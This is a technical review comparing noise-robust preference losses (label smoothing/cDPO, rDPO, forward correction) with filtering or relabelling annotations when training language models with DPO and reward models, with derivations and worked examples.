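# Noise-robust preference losses compared with filtering the annotations

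## Preference labels, flipped labels and the standard loss

Noise-robust preference losses are objectives for training language models on comparisons when some of the comparisons are wrong. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and train a model to give more responses like the preferred ones. Wrong labels train the model towards the worse response. A developer can try to find and remove them, or can leave the data alone and change the loss, the function that training minimises, so that wrong labels do less damage.

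*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining on raw text into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference fine-tuning deals with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and its data is noisier than instruction-tuning data.

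### From comparisons to a loss

Methods of collecting preference labels vary considerably. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), contractors compared two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point confidence scale, after a paid training round in which the researchers checked their answers. Most comparisons went to a single labeller because the researchers wanted as many comparisons as possible. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and every pair in a ranking became a comparison. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people about each pair and recruited specialists for science, code and languages other than English. The result is usually a preference pair: a prompt, two responses and a label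 for the preferred one.

Turning labels into a training signal takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the chance that the first response wins to

P* = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred with probability 0.5, and a reward gap of 2.2 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 0.9. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions behind this model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has one fixed reward, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias. The annotator picks the response that looks better to them, and the difference between their biases on the two responses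 follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the only randomness in a label comes from which annotator judges the pair.

The older way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the labelled winner and l the loser. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to earn high scores without straying far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. The ideal solution to the tuning problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The number β sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref), with π and π_ref the two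 models' probabilities for the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the rewards. The margin becomes

z = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

and the DPO loss is −log σ(z). This is the reward-model loss with a different expression for the reward, so a repair to one usually carries over to the other.

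Each training step raises the probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the loser, in proportion to a gradient weight of σ(−z). The weight is about 0.05 at a margin z of 3, 0.5 at zero, and 0.95 at −3, where the model strongly favours the labelled loser. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels therefore get the most weight. This is useful when the labels are clean, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. But when a label is flipped, the model may disagree with it because the model's ranking is correct, and the wrong label then gets almost full weight. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise DPO for this in *ROPO*.

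### Two meanings of noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with P* = 0.9 is labeled in favor of the lower-reward response one time in ten, even if every annotator judges carefully and honestly. For close pairs, this happens nearly half the time. Sun and colleagues consider a case where both responses come from the same model and their rewards follow a normal distribution. In their baseline setting, only about 67.5% of labels match the true order of the rewards, even with no other source of error. The figure rises with more discerning annotators or more varied responses, and reaches 84% when the quantity that combines the two increases tenfold.

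The standard loss does not need to be changed for this kind of noise, because minimizing it gives a maximum-likelihood fit to labels with exactly this noise. The share of surprising labels indicates how large the reward gap is.

A flip is a separate event that reverses the label after the honest judgement. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe annotation in two stages. The annotator makes a choice that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the recorded answer may then be corrupted, such as by distraction or deliberate tampering. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the idea earlier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short clips. They assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making some errors however lopsided the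 comparison, whereas the Bradley-Terry error rate approaches zero as the reward gap grows. Since a random answer is right half the time, their assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

Some experiments simulate random choices and flipped labels separately. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, have one setting for how random their choices are and another for the chance that they reverse an answer after choosing it. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) also simulates both, but counts a label as noisy whenever it disagrees with a "gold" reward model. Its "20% noise" can therefore consist entirely of Bradley-Terry randomness. In that case, a loss that used 20% as its flip rate would correct for flips that never happened.

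### Where flips fall

Uniform flips reverse each pair's label with the same probability ε. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their theory on this assumption, as do Liang and colleagues. It is attractive because one number describes all the errors. Liang and colleagues point out that the order in which a dataset lists two responses is arbitrary, so a separate rate for each direction of error would add nothing.

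The probability ε_x of a pair-dependent flip varies with the prompt and the responses. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed rate is unrealistic because mistakes depend on what the annotator is reading. They estimate ε_x from the length of the responses, since long ones tire the annotator; from how predictable the text is to a language model; and from the gap between the two implicit rewards, since similar responses are hard to tell apart.

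When flips depend on the annotator, each person has their own flip rate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator judges each pair carefully with some personal probability and otherwise picks at random, so someone who is careless on 30% of pairs has a flip rate of 15%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which a table for each annotator gives the probability of each answer for each possible true preference. This table can represent systematic bias as well as carelessness. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each annotator in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, and found that most were close to 1, with a persistent tail of much lower values. These estimates depend on agreement with the model being trained, so a low one may reflect unusual taste rather than careless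 work.

### How often annotators disagree

Papers on robust losses often begin by saying that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. Gao and colleagues collected the noise rates this range is based on, including 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench (a set of chat questions), 22% for a language-model judge on Reddit summaries, and about 35% for a reward model on answers to web questions.

Direct measurements of agreement give similar figures. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons, and the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another on 73%. Agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers was 72.6%. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, agreement among annotators with university degrees averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% by type of task. Disagreement with machine labels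 is similar. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model's preferences differed from the labels on 22.9% of 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset annotated by GPT-4. The experimenters had added no flips to those pairs.

None of these numbers is a flip rate, partly because either annotator's mistake can cause a disagreement. Two annotators who err independently on 17% of pairs disagree on 28% of them, so 72% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 17% even if every disagreement came from a mistake.

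The larger reason for disagreement is that people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators picked opposite winners on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences. One prompt asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either the 356-word response or the 53-word one. In the samples of disagreements they read, length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which one reader may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also attributes disagreement to ambiguity and differing values. Even trained annotators could not confidently settle many of the pairs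 collected for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

Not all disagreement in preference labels comes from differences in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in many countries, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they rated. Differences between people cannot explain these conflicts, though differences between the prompts might explain some of them. Agreement among the summarisation researchers also rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

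High agreement figures need to be read as carefully as low ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They computed it after keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. Zhang and colleagues kept all the annotations for the earlier HelpSteer2 and got 0.389. The annotation tasks differed, but selection must account for much of the gap.

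Liu and colleagues conclude that a preference typically has no "true label". If so, a flip rate ε is meaningful only relative to a stated standard, such as the share of a population that prefers the first response, an expert's verdict or a gold reward model. Two teams using different standards can report different values of ε for the same data and both be right.

### What uniform flips do to the standard loss

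Once the standard is fixed, the effect of uniform flips takes one line to derive. A label names the first response either because the honest judgement did and no flip occurred, or because the honest judgement went the other way and a flip reversed it:

p̃ = (1 − ε)P* + ε(1 − P*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P*.

If a pair has P* = 0.9 and the flip rate is 0.2, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Of the 26% of labels that favour the second response, 8 percentage points are unflipped minority judgements and 18 are flipped majority judgements.

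Liang and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest expected DPO loss on such data assigns the pair this probability, 0.74. At that point, 74% of labels push the margin up with gradient weight 0.26 and 26% push it down with weight 0.74, so the two effects cancel.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P* − ½). As long as ε is below one half, the two differences have the same sign, so the better response stays ahead and only its lead shrinks. The margin that the model learns shrinks as well, and by more on clear-cut pairs:

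| Clean probability P* | Observed probability p̃ at ε = 0.2 | Margin from clean labels | Margin from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

In DPO, a smaller margin means that the model moves less far from its reference. This is a real drawback, but a lower β makes up for much of it, and in no case in the table does a worse response rank above a better one. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match every pair, uniform flips would do little harm, so serious harm requires limited data, a less flexible model or flips that are not uniform.

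**Finite data.** If three annotators label the pair in the example and the majority decides, they pick the wrong response 3% of the time without flips and 17% with them. Most pairs get only one label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for their own corrected loss and a simplified class of models, an error bound that scales as 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), where ε is the flip rate, d the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping that bound the same takes 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.2 as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 0.4.

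For a single label, −log σ(z) has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. A network large enough to treat each pair separately will therefore learn a flipped label with rising confidence and never settle at 0.74. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a single pass over shuffled comparisons was enough to overfit the reward model, because each response appeared in several of them. Xu and colleagues draw on evidence that networks learn general patterns before they fit noisy examples, so the model's own predictions are useful early in training.

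Reward margins have to add up across pairs. If A beats B and B beats C by a margin of 2.2 each, A beats C by 4.4. Flipping labels at a rate of 0.2 shrinks the two shorter margins to 1.05 each and the long one to 1.34, but the long one would have to be 2.1 to equal their sum. No set of rewards fits all three margins, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

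**Non-uniform flips.** If annotators consistently choose the longer answer on some kind of question even when it is worse, the flip rate ε_x can exceed one half for those questions. With P* = 0.9 and ε_x = 0.6, the observed probability that the better response is preferred is 0.42, so the worse response is chosen more often. More data of the same kind reinforces the wrong ranking.

Gao and colleagues measured the combined damage by training a small, 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They used the gold reward model to compare its responses with the starting model's. When noise was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Xu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both cite the larger drop without giving the noise range it applies to. At equal rates,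 Bradley-Terry randomness and uniform flips did about the same harm, which suggests that with limited data the share of misleading labels matters more than their source.

### Remove, relabel or keep

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can remove those pairs, relabel them, or keep every pair as it is and change the loss. Removing a pair discards a sound label whenever the suspicion is mistaken, and honest minority judgements will always look suspicious. Relabelling keeps the pair, but each mistaken suspicion creates a new flipped label. The simplest change to the loss is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Changing the loss avoids having to decide which individual labels are wrong, but it relies on an assumption about how the errors arise, and several of these losses also require a numerical value for ε.

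## Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Label smoothing comes from image classification. A classifier normally trains towards a target of 1 for the correct category and 0 for every other one. Its output for the correct category can approach 1 but never reach it, so more confidence always lowers the loss. In 2016 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, working on the Inception image classifier, moved a little of the target from the correct category to the others, so that the loss is lowest at a finite level of confidence. Researchers have since used the method to counter wrong labels as well as overfitting.

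A preference pair has only two categories, so smoothing sets the target at 1 − ε for the labelled winner and ε for the loser. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied this to DPO in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. The result is conservative DPO, or cDPO, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write its loss as

(1 − ε)·(−log σ(z)) + ε·(−log σ(−z)).

The first term is the DPO loss for the recorded label, and the second is the loss for the opposite label. Because −log σ(−z) equals −log σ(z) + z, the sum simplifies to −log σ(z) + εz, which is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty of ε per unit of margin.

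### Where training stops

Label smoothing changes the gradient weight from σ(−z) to σ(−z) − ε, where z is the margin. Training on a single pair stops when this weight reaches zero, at σ(z) = 1 − ε, or z = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. For ε = 0.1, that is log 9, about 2.2. At larger margins the weight is negative, so each step reduces the margin.

| Margin z | DPO weight | cDPO weight at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
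| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Smoothing matters most for pairs where the model already agrees with the label. A label that the model strongly contradicts may well be flipped, yet it keeps a weight of 0.85. Its influence relative to an undecided pair rises slightly, from 1.9 times under DPO to 2.1 times under cDPO. cDPO therefore does little to correct DPO's tendency to give wrong labels almost full weight.

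The cap also applies only to the gap between the two responses. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing the loss on a pair fixes only how much the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grows from its value under the reference model. With ε and β both at 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, though this is a modest change per token when spread over the hundreds of tokens in a typical response. Any two probabilities in the right ratio give the same loss, so both responses can become less likely than they were before training, with the lost probability going to text outside the dataset. Asadi and colleagues add a separate penalty to control this, since smoothing does not.

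cDPO is closely related to IPO, another alternative to the DPO loss. IPO minimises (z − ½)², so it pulls every pair's margin z towards 0.5, which is also cDPO's target when ε is about 0.38. The IPO gradient grows without limit as the margin moves away from its target, whereas the cDPO gradient weight always stays between −ε and 1 − ε.

### A second round of flips

Suppose a developer estimates that 20% of labels are flipped and sets ε to 0.2. In the running example, where flips have already reduced the clean 0.9 to 0.74, the expected cDPO loss is lowest at

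0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644.

Conservative DPO leaves the model further from a preference probability of 0.9 than plain DPO does. The margin is 0.59 with conservative DPO, compared with 1.05 for plain DPO on the same flipped labels and 2.20 for plain DPO on clean ones.

This happens because the cDPO loss equals the average DPO loss after randomly flipping each label with probability ε. If 20% of labels are already wrong, flipping each label with 20% probability raises the total to 32%, rather than 40%, because some flips restore the correct label. The better response still ranks first, but smoothing further weakens the preference that the developer wanted to recover.

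Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' derivation of cDPO shows where the correction for flips is lost. They start from the probability of the recorded label when flips are possible, which gives the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]. Here σ(z) represents the clean preference, and the formula accounts for flips before comparing it with the label. With unlimited data, this loss would be lowest at σ(z) = 0.9 in the example, the value that flips turn into the observed 0.74. They then use Jensen's inequality to replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, which gives cDPO as an upper bound. This change makes σ(z) match the smoothed label directly, without the allowance for flips.

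This is easy to overlook because of the name of a setting in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. The *TRL documentation* lists `label_smoothing` as the argument for cDPO, with values from 0 to 0.5 and a default of 0. The same argument sets the flip rate for rDPO, the corrected loss. A newer page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, describes it as a way to model the probability of a flip when the user selects the robust loss. Setting it to 0.2 would move the example towards 0.644 under cDPO and towards 0.9 under rDPO.

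### When the restraint helps

The cap limits how confidently a large network can memorise a flipped label. With ε = 0.1, its margin on such a label stops at 2.2 in the wrong direction. The network still ranks that pair wrongly, but training is less likely to distort parameters shared with other pairs.

Smoothing can help even when no label is flipped. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The ideal gradient for a pair with P* = 0.9 would train the model towards 0.9, but a single hard label gives a target of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Smoothing brings these two targets closer together, which reduces the variance but moves their average away from 0.9. The value of ε that minimises the expected squared error is 2P*(1 − P*), which is 0.18 here and cuts that error by 36%. The best ε is zero for a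 pair on which everyone agrees and rises to 0.5 for an evenly split pair, where it cancels the label altogether.

This calculation covers one pair at a time, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to extend to larger batches. Averaging over many pairs also reduces variance but leaves the bias in place, so the benefit of smoothing should shrink as data accumulates. Their synthetic experiments are consistent with a benefit on small datasets. They trained logistic regressions with 20 to 500 parameters on 50 to 1,000 examples, setting each example's smoothing from its true probability. Setting ε to the smaller of P* and 1 − P* gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing, and the rule based on squared error gave less variable results. A developer with real preference data does not know the true probabilities that these rules require.

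Training may also end before the cap matters. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse DPO and related losses after a finite number of steps, which they argue is closer to practice than assuming convergence. In a short run at a low learning rate, many margins may never reach the cap of 2.2. Smoothing then mostly slows learning. At a margin of zero, an ε of 0.1 makes each pair's gradient 20% smaller.

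### Smoothing, relabelling and margins in reward models

The same loss works for a reward model, with the difference between two rewards in place of the DPO margin. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tested it alongside two other fixes on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. To identify suspect labels, they first trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over the ten models.

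About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. As a check on the measure, GPT-4 relabeled the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 makes errors too, but the relationship between strength and agreement is strong.

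They then sorted the data by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other six tenths all produced useful models, although the tenth with the strongest preferences did not produce the best one.

Relabelling the weakest pairs turned them into useful training data. By GPT-4's judgement, relabelling all 500 of the lowest validation pairs would have corrected about 418 labels and spoiled 82. Smoothing is more cautious because, with ε below one half, it still trains the model towards the recorded winner of a suspect pair, but only up to a limited gap. This suits pairs near zero, where neither label is very reliable, better than pairs that are probably flipped.

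Smoothing also helped on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where few labels are likely to be wrong. Without it, the training loss on those pairs fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Smoothing prevented the rapid fall and improved performance considerably by reducing overfitting, which was its original purpose.

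The third repair, an adaptive margin, changes the loss to −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), where m is the pair's preference strength. The printed formula puts m outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear. With the margin, the gradient weight of a pair with a strength of 3 falls to 0.5 only when its reward gap reaches 3. Adding smoothing gives each pair a finite target gap of m + log[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.1, the target is 5.2 for that pair and 2.2 for an ambiguous pair with zero strength. This may explain why the combination worked especially well on strong preferences, since the margin keeps the two rewards apart and smoothing stops the gap from growing indefinitely.

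Wang and colleagues compared standard training with four methods: relabelling the suspect pairs, relabelling them and adding adaptive margins, using margins alone, and combining margins with smoothing applied only to pairs of negative strength. Standard training and margins alone scored best on the original validation labels, but their scores fluctuated on the labels GPT-4 had checked. The three methods that treated suspect labels were steadier. They also gave more stable reinforcement learning after the researchers removed the penalty that normally keeps the model near its reference. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, all four methods clearly improved responses to harmful prompts and helped less on ordinary requests, for which the test used only 100 prompts. These results support smoothing labels that another method has already identified as doubtful, but they offer little evidence about applying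 one ε to a whole dataset.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did smooth the whole dataset in one test. They flipped 40% of 10,000 labels, trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. Label smoothing in the reward model raised the average score after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.87, compared with 0.99 from clean labels. In DPO, smoothing lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.83.

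A plausible explanation for the difference is that shrinking the margin limits DPO more than reinforcement learning. For a pair whose clean winner is certain, DPO's best margin under 40% flips is 0.41, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 reduces it to 0.08. With so small a margin, a DPO model would hardly move from its reference, but a reinforcement learning algorithm can still optimize a compressed reward if the better responses score higher.

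*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies adaptive margins to DPO. It infers them from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, so nobody has to rate strength on a numerical scale. When those comparisons were chosen at random, the trained model wrote better responses than models trained using DPO with fixed or score-based margins. Choosing them iteratively made the model more accurate at identifying preferred responses within the training domain, but made the responses it wrote worse.

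### A separate target for each pair

When several people judge a pair, the share of votes can replace the fixed target of 1 − ε. If three of four annotators prefer a response, the target is 0.75 and training on the pair stops at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. Vote shares improve on uniform smoothing because they average to the observed probability. In the running example, they lead to 0.74 instead of 0.644, with less variance than single labels. They cannot recover the true probability of 0.9 because the votes also contain the flips.

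Geometric averaging instead multiplies the margin by 2v − 1, where v is the vote share, before applying the DPO loss. A 75% vote halves the margin, and an even split removes the pair's gradient. The loss for any other pair has no minimum at a finite margin, so this method gives weak preferences less weight but does not cap the model's confidence in them.

Most datasets have too few votes for either method, but a model's own predictions can be used instead. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proposed iterative data smoothing in 2024 to reduce overfitting in reward models. It gradually moves the labels towards the model's predictions during training. Huang and colleagues group pairs by the model's current confidence and count how often its preferred response differs from the labelled one. If they differ for 10% of the pairs in a group, the whole group gets an ε of 0.1. The count adds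 almost no computation because it uses predictions already made during training.

This still shrinks the preferences toward 0.5. When training converges on clean data, a pair with P* = 0.9 gets a learned probability of 0.82. In the flipped example, where the observed probability is 0.74, the same formula gives about 0.62, which is lower than the result of uniform smoothing at 0.2. The method weakens the learned preference whenever annotators disagree, even if the minority judgements are honest.

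It nevertheless beat DPO in head-to-head comparisons on Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, judged by both GPT-4 and a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues trained on existing preference data without flipping any labels, so the gains may come from less overfitting and do not establish that the method tolerates wrong labels. Changing the initial ε made little difference.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer preference data is quite different. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Because the two Qwen models differ so much in ability, close calls and flipped labels should be rarer. Their responses may also differ consistently in style, and the trained model could learn those differences. They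 would resemble the surface patterns in the strongest HH-RLHF preferences, where smoothing did help.

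## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Label smoothing moves the learned preference further from the clean one than the flips alone do. A developer who knows the flip rate can aim for the clean preference directly. Uniform flips turn P* into p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P*, and solving for P* gives

P* = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In the running example, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. It can't be applied to individual pairs, because most have a single label and their p̃ is unknown. The correction therefore has to go into the loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this for image and text classifiers. Forward correction adds the flips to the model's prediction and compares the result with the recorded label. Backward correction leaves the prediction unchanged and adjusts the loss so that the flips cancel on average.

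### Adding the flips to the prediction

For preference pairs, forward correction gives the loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues started from when they derived cDPO:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

The bracketed expression is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. Minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation for labels that contain flips, so we can call it the in-likelihood correction. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the method to Copas's 1988 work on logistic regression with misrecorded outcomes.

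Christiano and colleagues used the same form in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they replaced the predicted probability σ(z) with 0.9σ(z) + 0.1 × 0.5, which is the bracket above with ε = 0.05. Every prediction then lies between 5% and 95%. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, whereas the standard loss is unbounded.

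If q denotes the bracketed term, the expected loss on a pair is −p̃ log q − (1 − p̃) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p̃. In the running example, that means 0.2 + 0.6σ(z) = 0.74, so σ(z) = 0.9. Because the formula accounts for the flips, the model's own probability σ(z) matches the preference probability before any labels were flipped.

### Cancelling the flips on average

Backward correction gives rDPO. With L(z) = −log σ(z) for the ordinary DPO loss, the rDPO loss is

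[(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

The proof that flips cancel takes a few lines. Suppose the honest judgement on a pair corresponds to a margin of z. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records that judgement, and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε a flip reverses it, which swaps z and −z in the expression. Averaging the two cases, L(z) gets the coefficient

[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1,

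and L(−z) gets [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0. What remains is L(z), the DPO loss on the clean label. This holds at every margin, so the average rDPO loss on flipped labels equals the average DPO loss on clean ones for any model at all, trained or untrained. Its minimum in the running example is therefore also at 0.9.

Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, the formula simplifies to L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). In the same notation, cDPO is L(z) + εz. The extra term therefore penalizes a larger margin z in cDPO and rewards it in rDPO. The sign is easy to get wrong. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign and no denominator, which is the formula for cDPO. Using that formula with ε = 0.2 would train the running example towards 0.644.

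The method comes from classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved the same result in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) for two categories that may have different flip rates. Setting the two rates equal gives exactly the rDPO formula. Patrini and colleagues extended the result to any number of categories by putting the flip probabilities in a matrix and multiplying the losses by its inverse. For preference pairs, the matrix has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε elsewhere, and inverting it produces the minus sign and the division by 1 − 2ε in the rDPO formula.

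Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also extend the correction to rankings of several responses. They assume that a wrong ranking is equally likely to be any of the other possible orders. This seems unrealistic, since annotators presumably swap neighbours in a ranking more often than they scramble it. The corrected loss also needs a term for every order, which means 24 terms for four responses and 362,880 for nine. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a different unbiased loss for pairs. It relates the model that DPO learns from flipped labels to the one it would learn from clean labels, and uses that relation to train the clean-label model directly.

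### In what sense the in-likelihood loss is biased

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject the in-likelihood loss because, like cDPO, it is biased. They are right that its value is biased. At the best point in the running example, the DPO loss on clean labels averages 0.325. On flipped labels, the rDPO loss also averages 0.325, but the in-likelihood loss averages 0.573 because flips make labels harder to predict.

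The objection fails for the location of the minimum, which is what a developer mostly cares about. Both corrections have their minimum at 0.9, and only cDPO moves it. Patrini and colleagues prove the general result that forward correction keeps the minimiser that clean labels would give, which is a weaker property than unbiasedness. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues add that the in-likelihood formula assigns the recorded label different log-odds from the clean one. It has to, because its purpose is to convert between the clean label's probability of 0.9, with log-odds of 2.20, and the recorded label's 0.74, with log-odds of 1.05.

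Unbiasedness matters for a model too simple to fit every pair. Such a model has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and with enough data rDPO leads it to the same trade-off that clean labels would. The in-likelihood loss weighs the errors differently and may lead to another trade-off. A large language model fine-tuned on some thousands of pairs can fit nearly anything, including the flips, so how the two losses behave on single labels matters more than their averages.

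### How hard each label pushes

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) rewrite the backward-corrected loss as the ordinary log loss with a shifted and scaled label. DPO trains the probability of the labelled winner towards 1, and cDPO trains it towards 1 − ε. For rDPO the target is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.125 when ε = 0.1. In each case the gradient weight is the target minus σ(z).

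| Loss (ε = 0.1) | Target for the labelled winner | Weight at z = −3 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| cDPO | 0.9 | 0.853 | 0.400 | −0.053 |
| rDPO | 1.125 | 1.078 | 0.625 | 0.172 |
| In-likelihood | depends on z | 0.262 | 0.400 | 0.042 |

No probability can reach 1.125, so rDPO never stops pushing the model towards the given label. Its weight on each pair is the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), and it is largest where the model most contradicts the label, which is where the label is most likely to be wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO follows flipped labels more aggressively than DPO does, but they argue that it also follows correct labels more aggressively, and correct labels are in the majority. rDPO therefore corrects for flipped labels across the dataset as a whole, not on individual pairs.

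At high flip rates, the bonus makes up most of the weight. With ε = 0.4 it equals 2, so the weights run from 2 to 3, and a pair that the model already ranks as labeled gets at least two-thirds as much weight as one it strongly ranks the other way. This removes nearly all of DPO's emphasis on pairs that the model ranks differently from their labels.

The in-likelihood loss also fits the pattern, with a target that moves. Its target is the posterior probability that the label is right, given what the model currently believes:

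(1 − ε)σ(z)/[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

At z = −3 the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.047. The label comes from a correctly recorded judgement with probability 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043, and from a flip with probability 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095. The label is therefore right with probability 0.043/0.138, or 0.31, and subtracting the model's 0.047 leaves a weight of 0.26. At z = −5 the weight falls to 0.05. The weight is largest at a margin of about −1.1, where the model moderately favours the other response, and it decreases on either side.

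This acts as a soft filter inside the loss. *RE-PO* later made the posterior explicit by estimating the probability that each label is correct and using it as the label's weight. Xu and colleagues get similar behaviour by letting the flip rate vary by pair. A pair's weight drops to zero when its flip rate reaches one half, and the update reverses direction above that.

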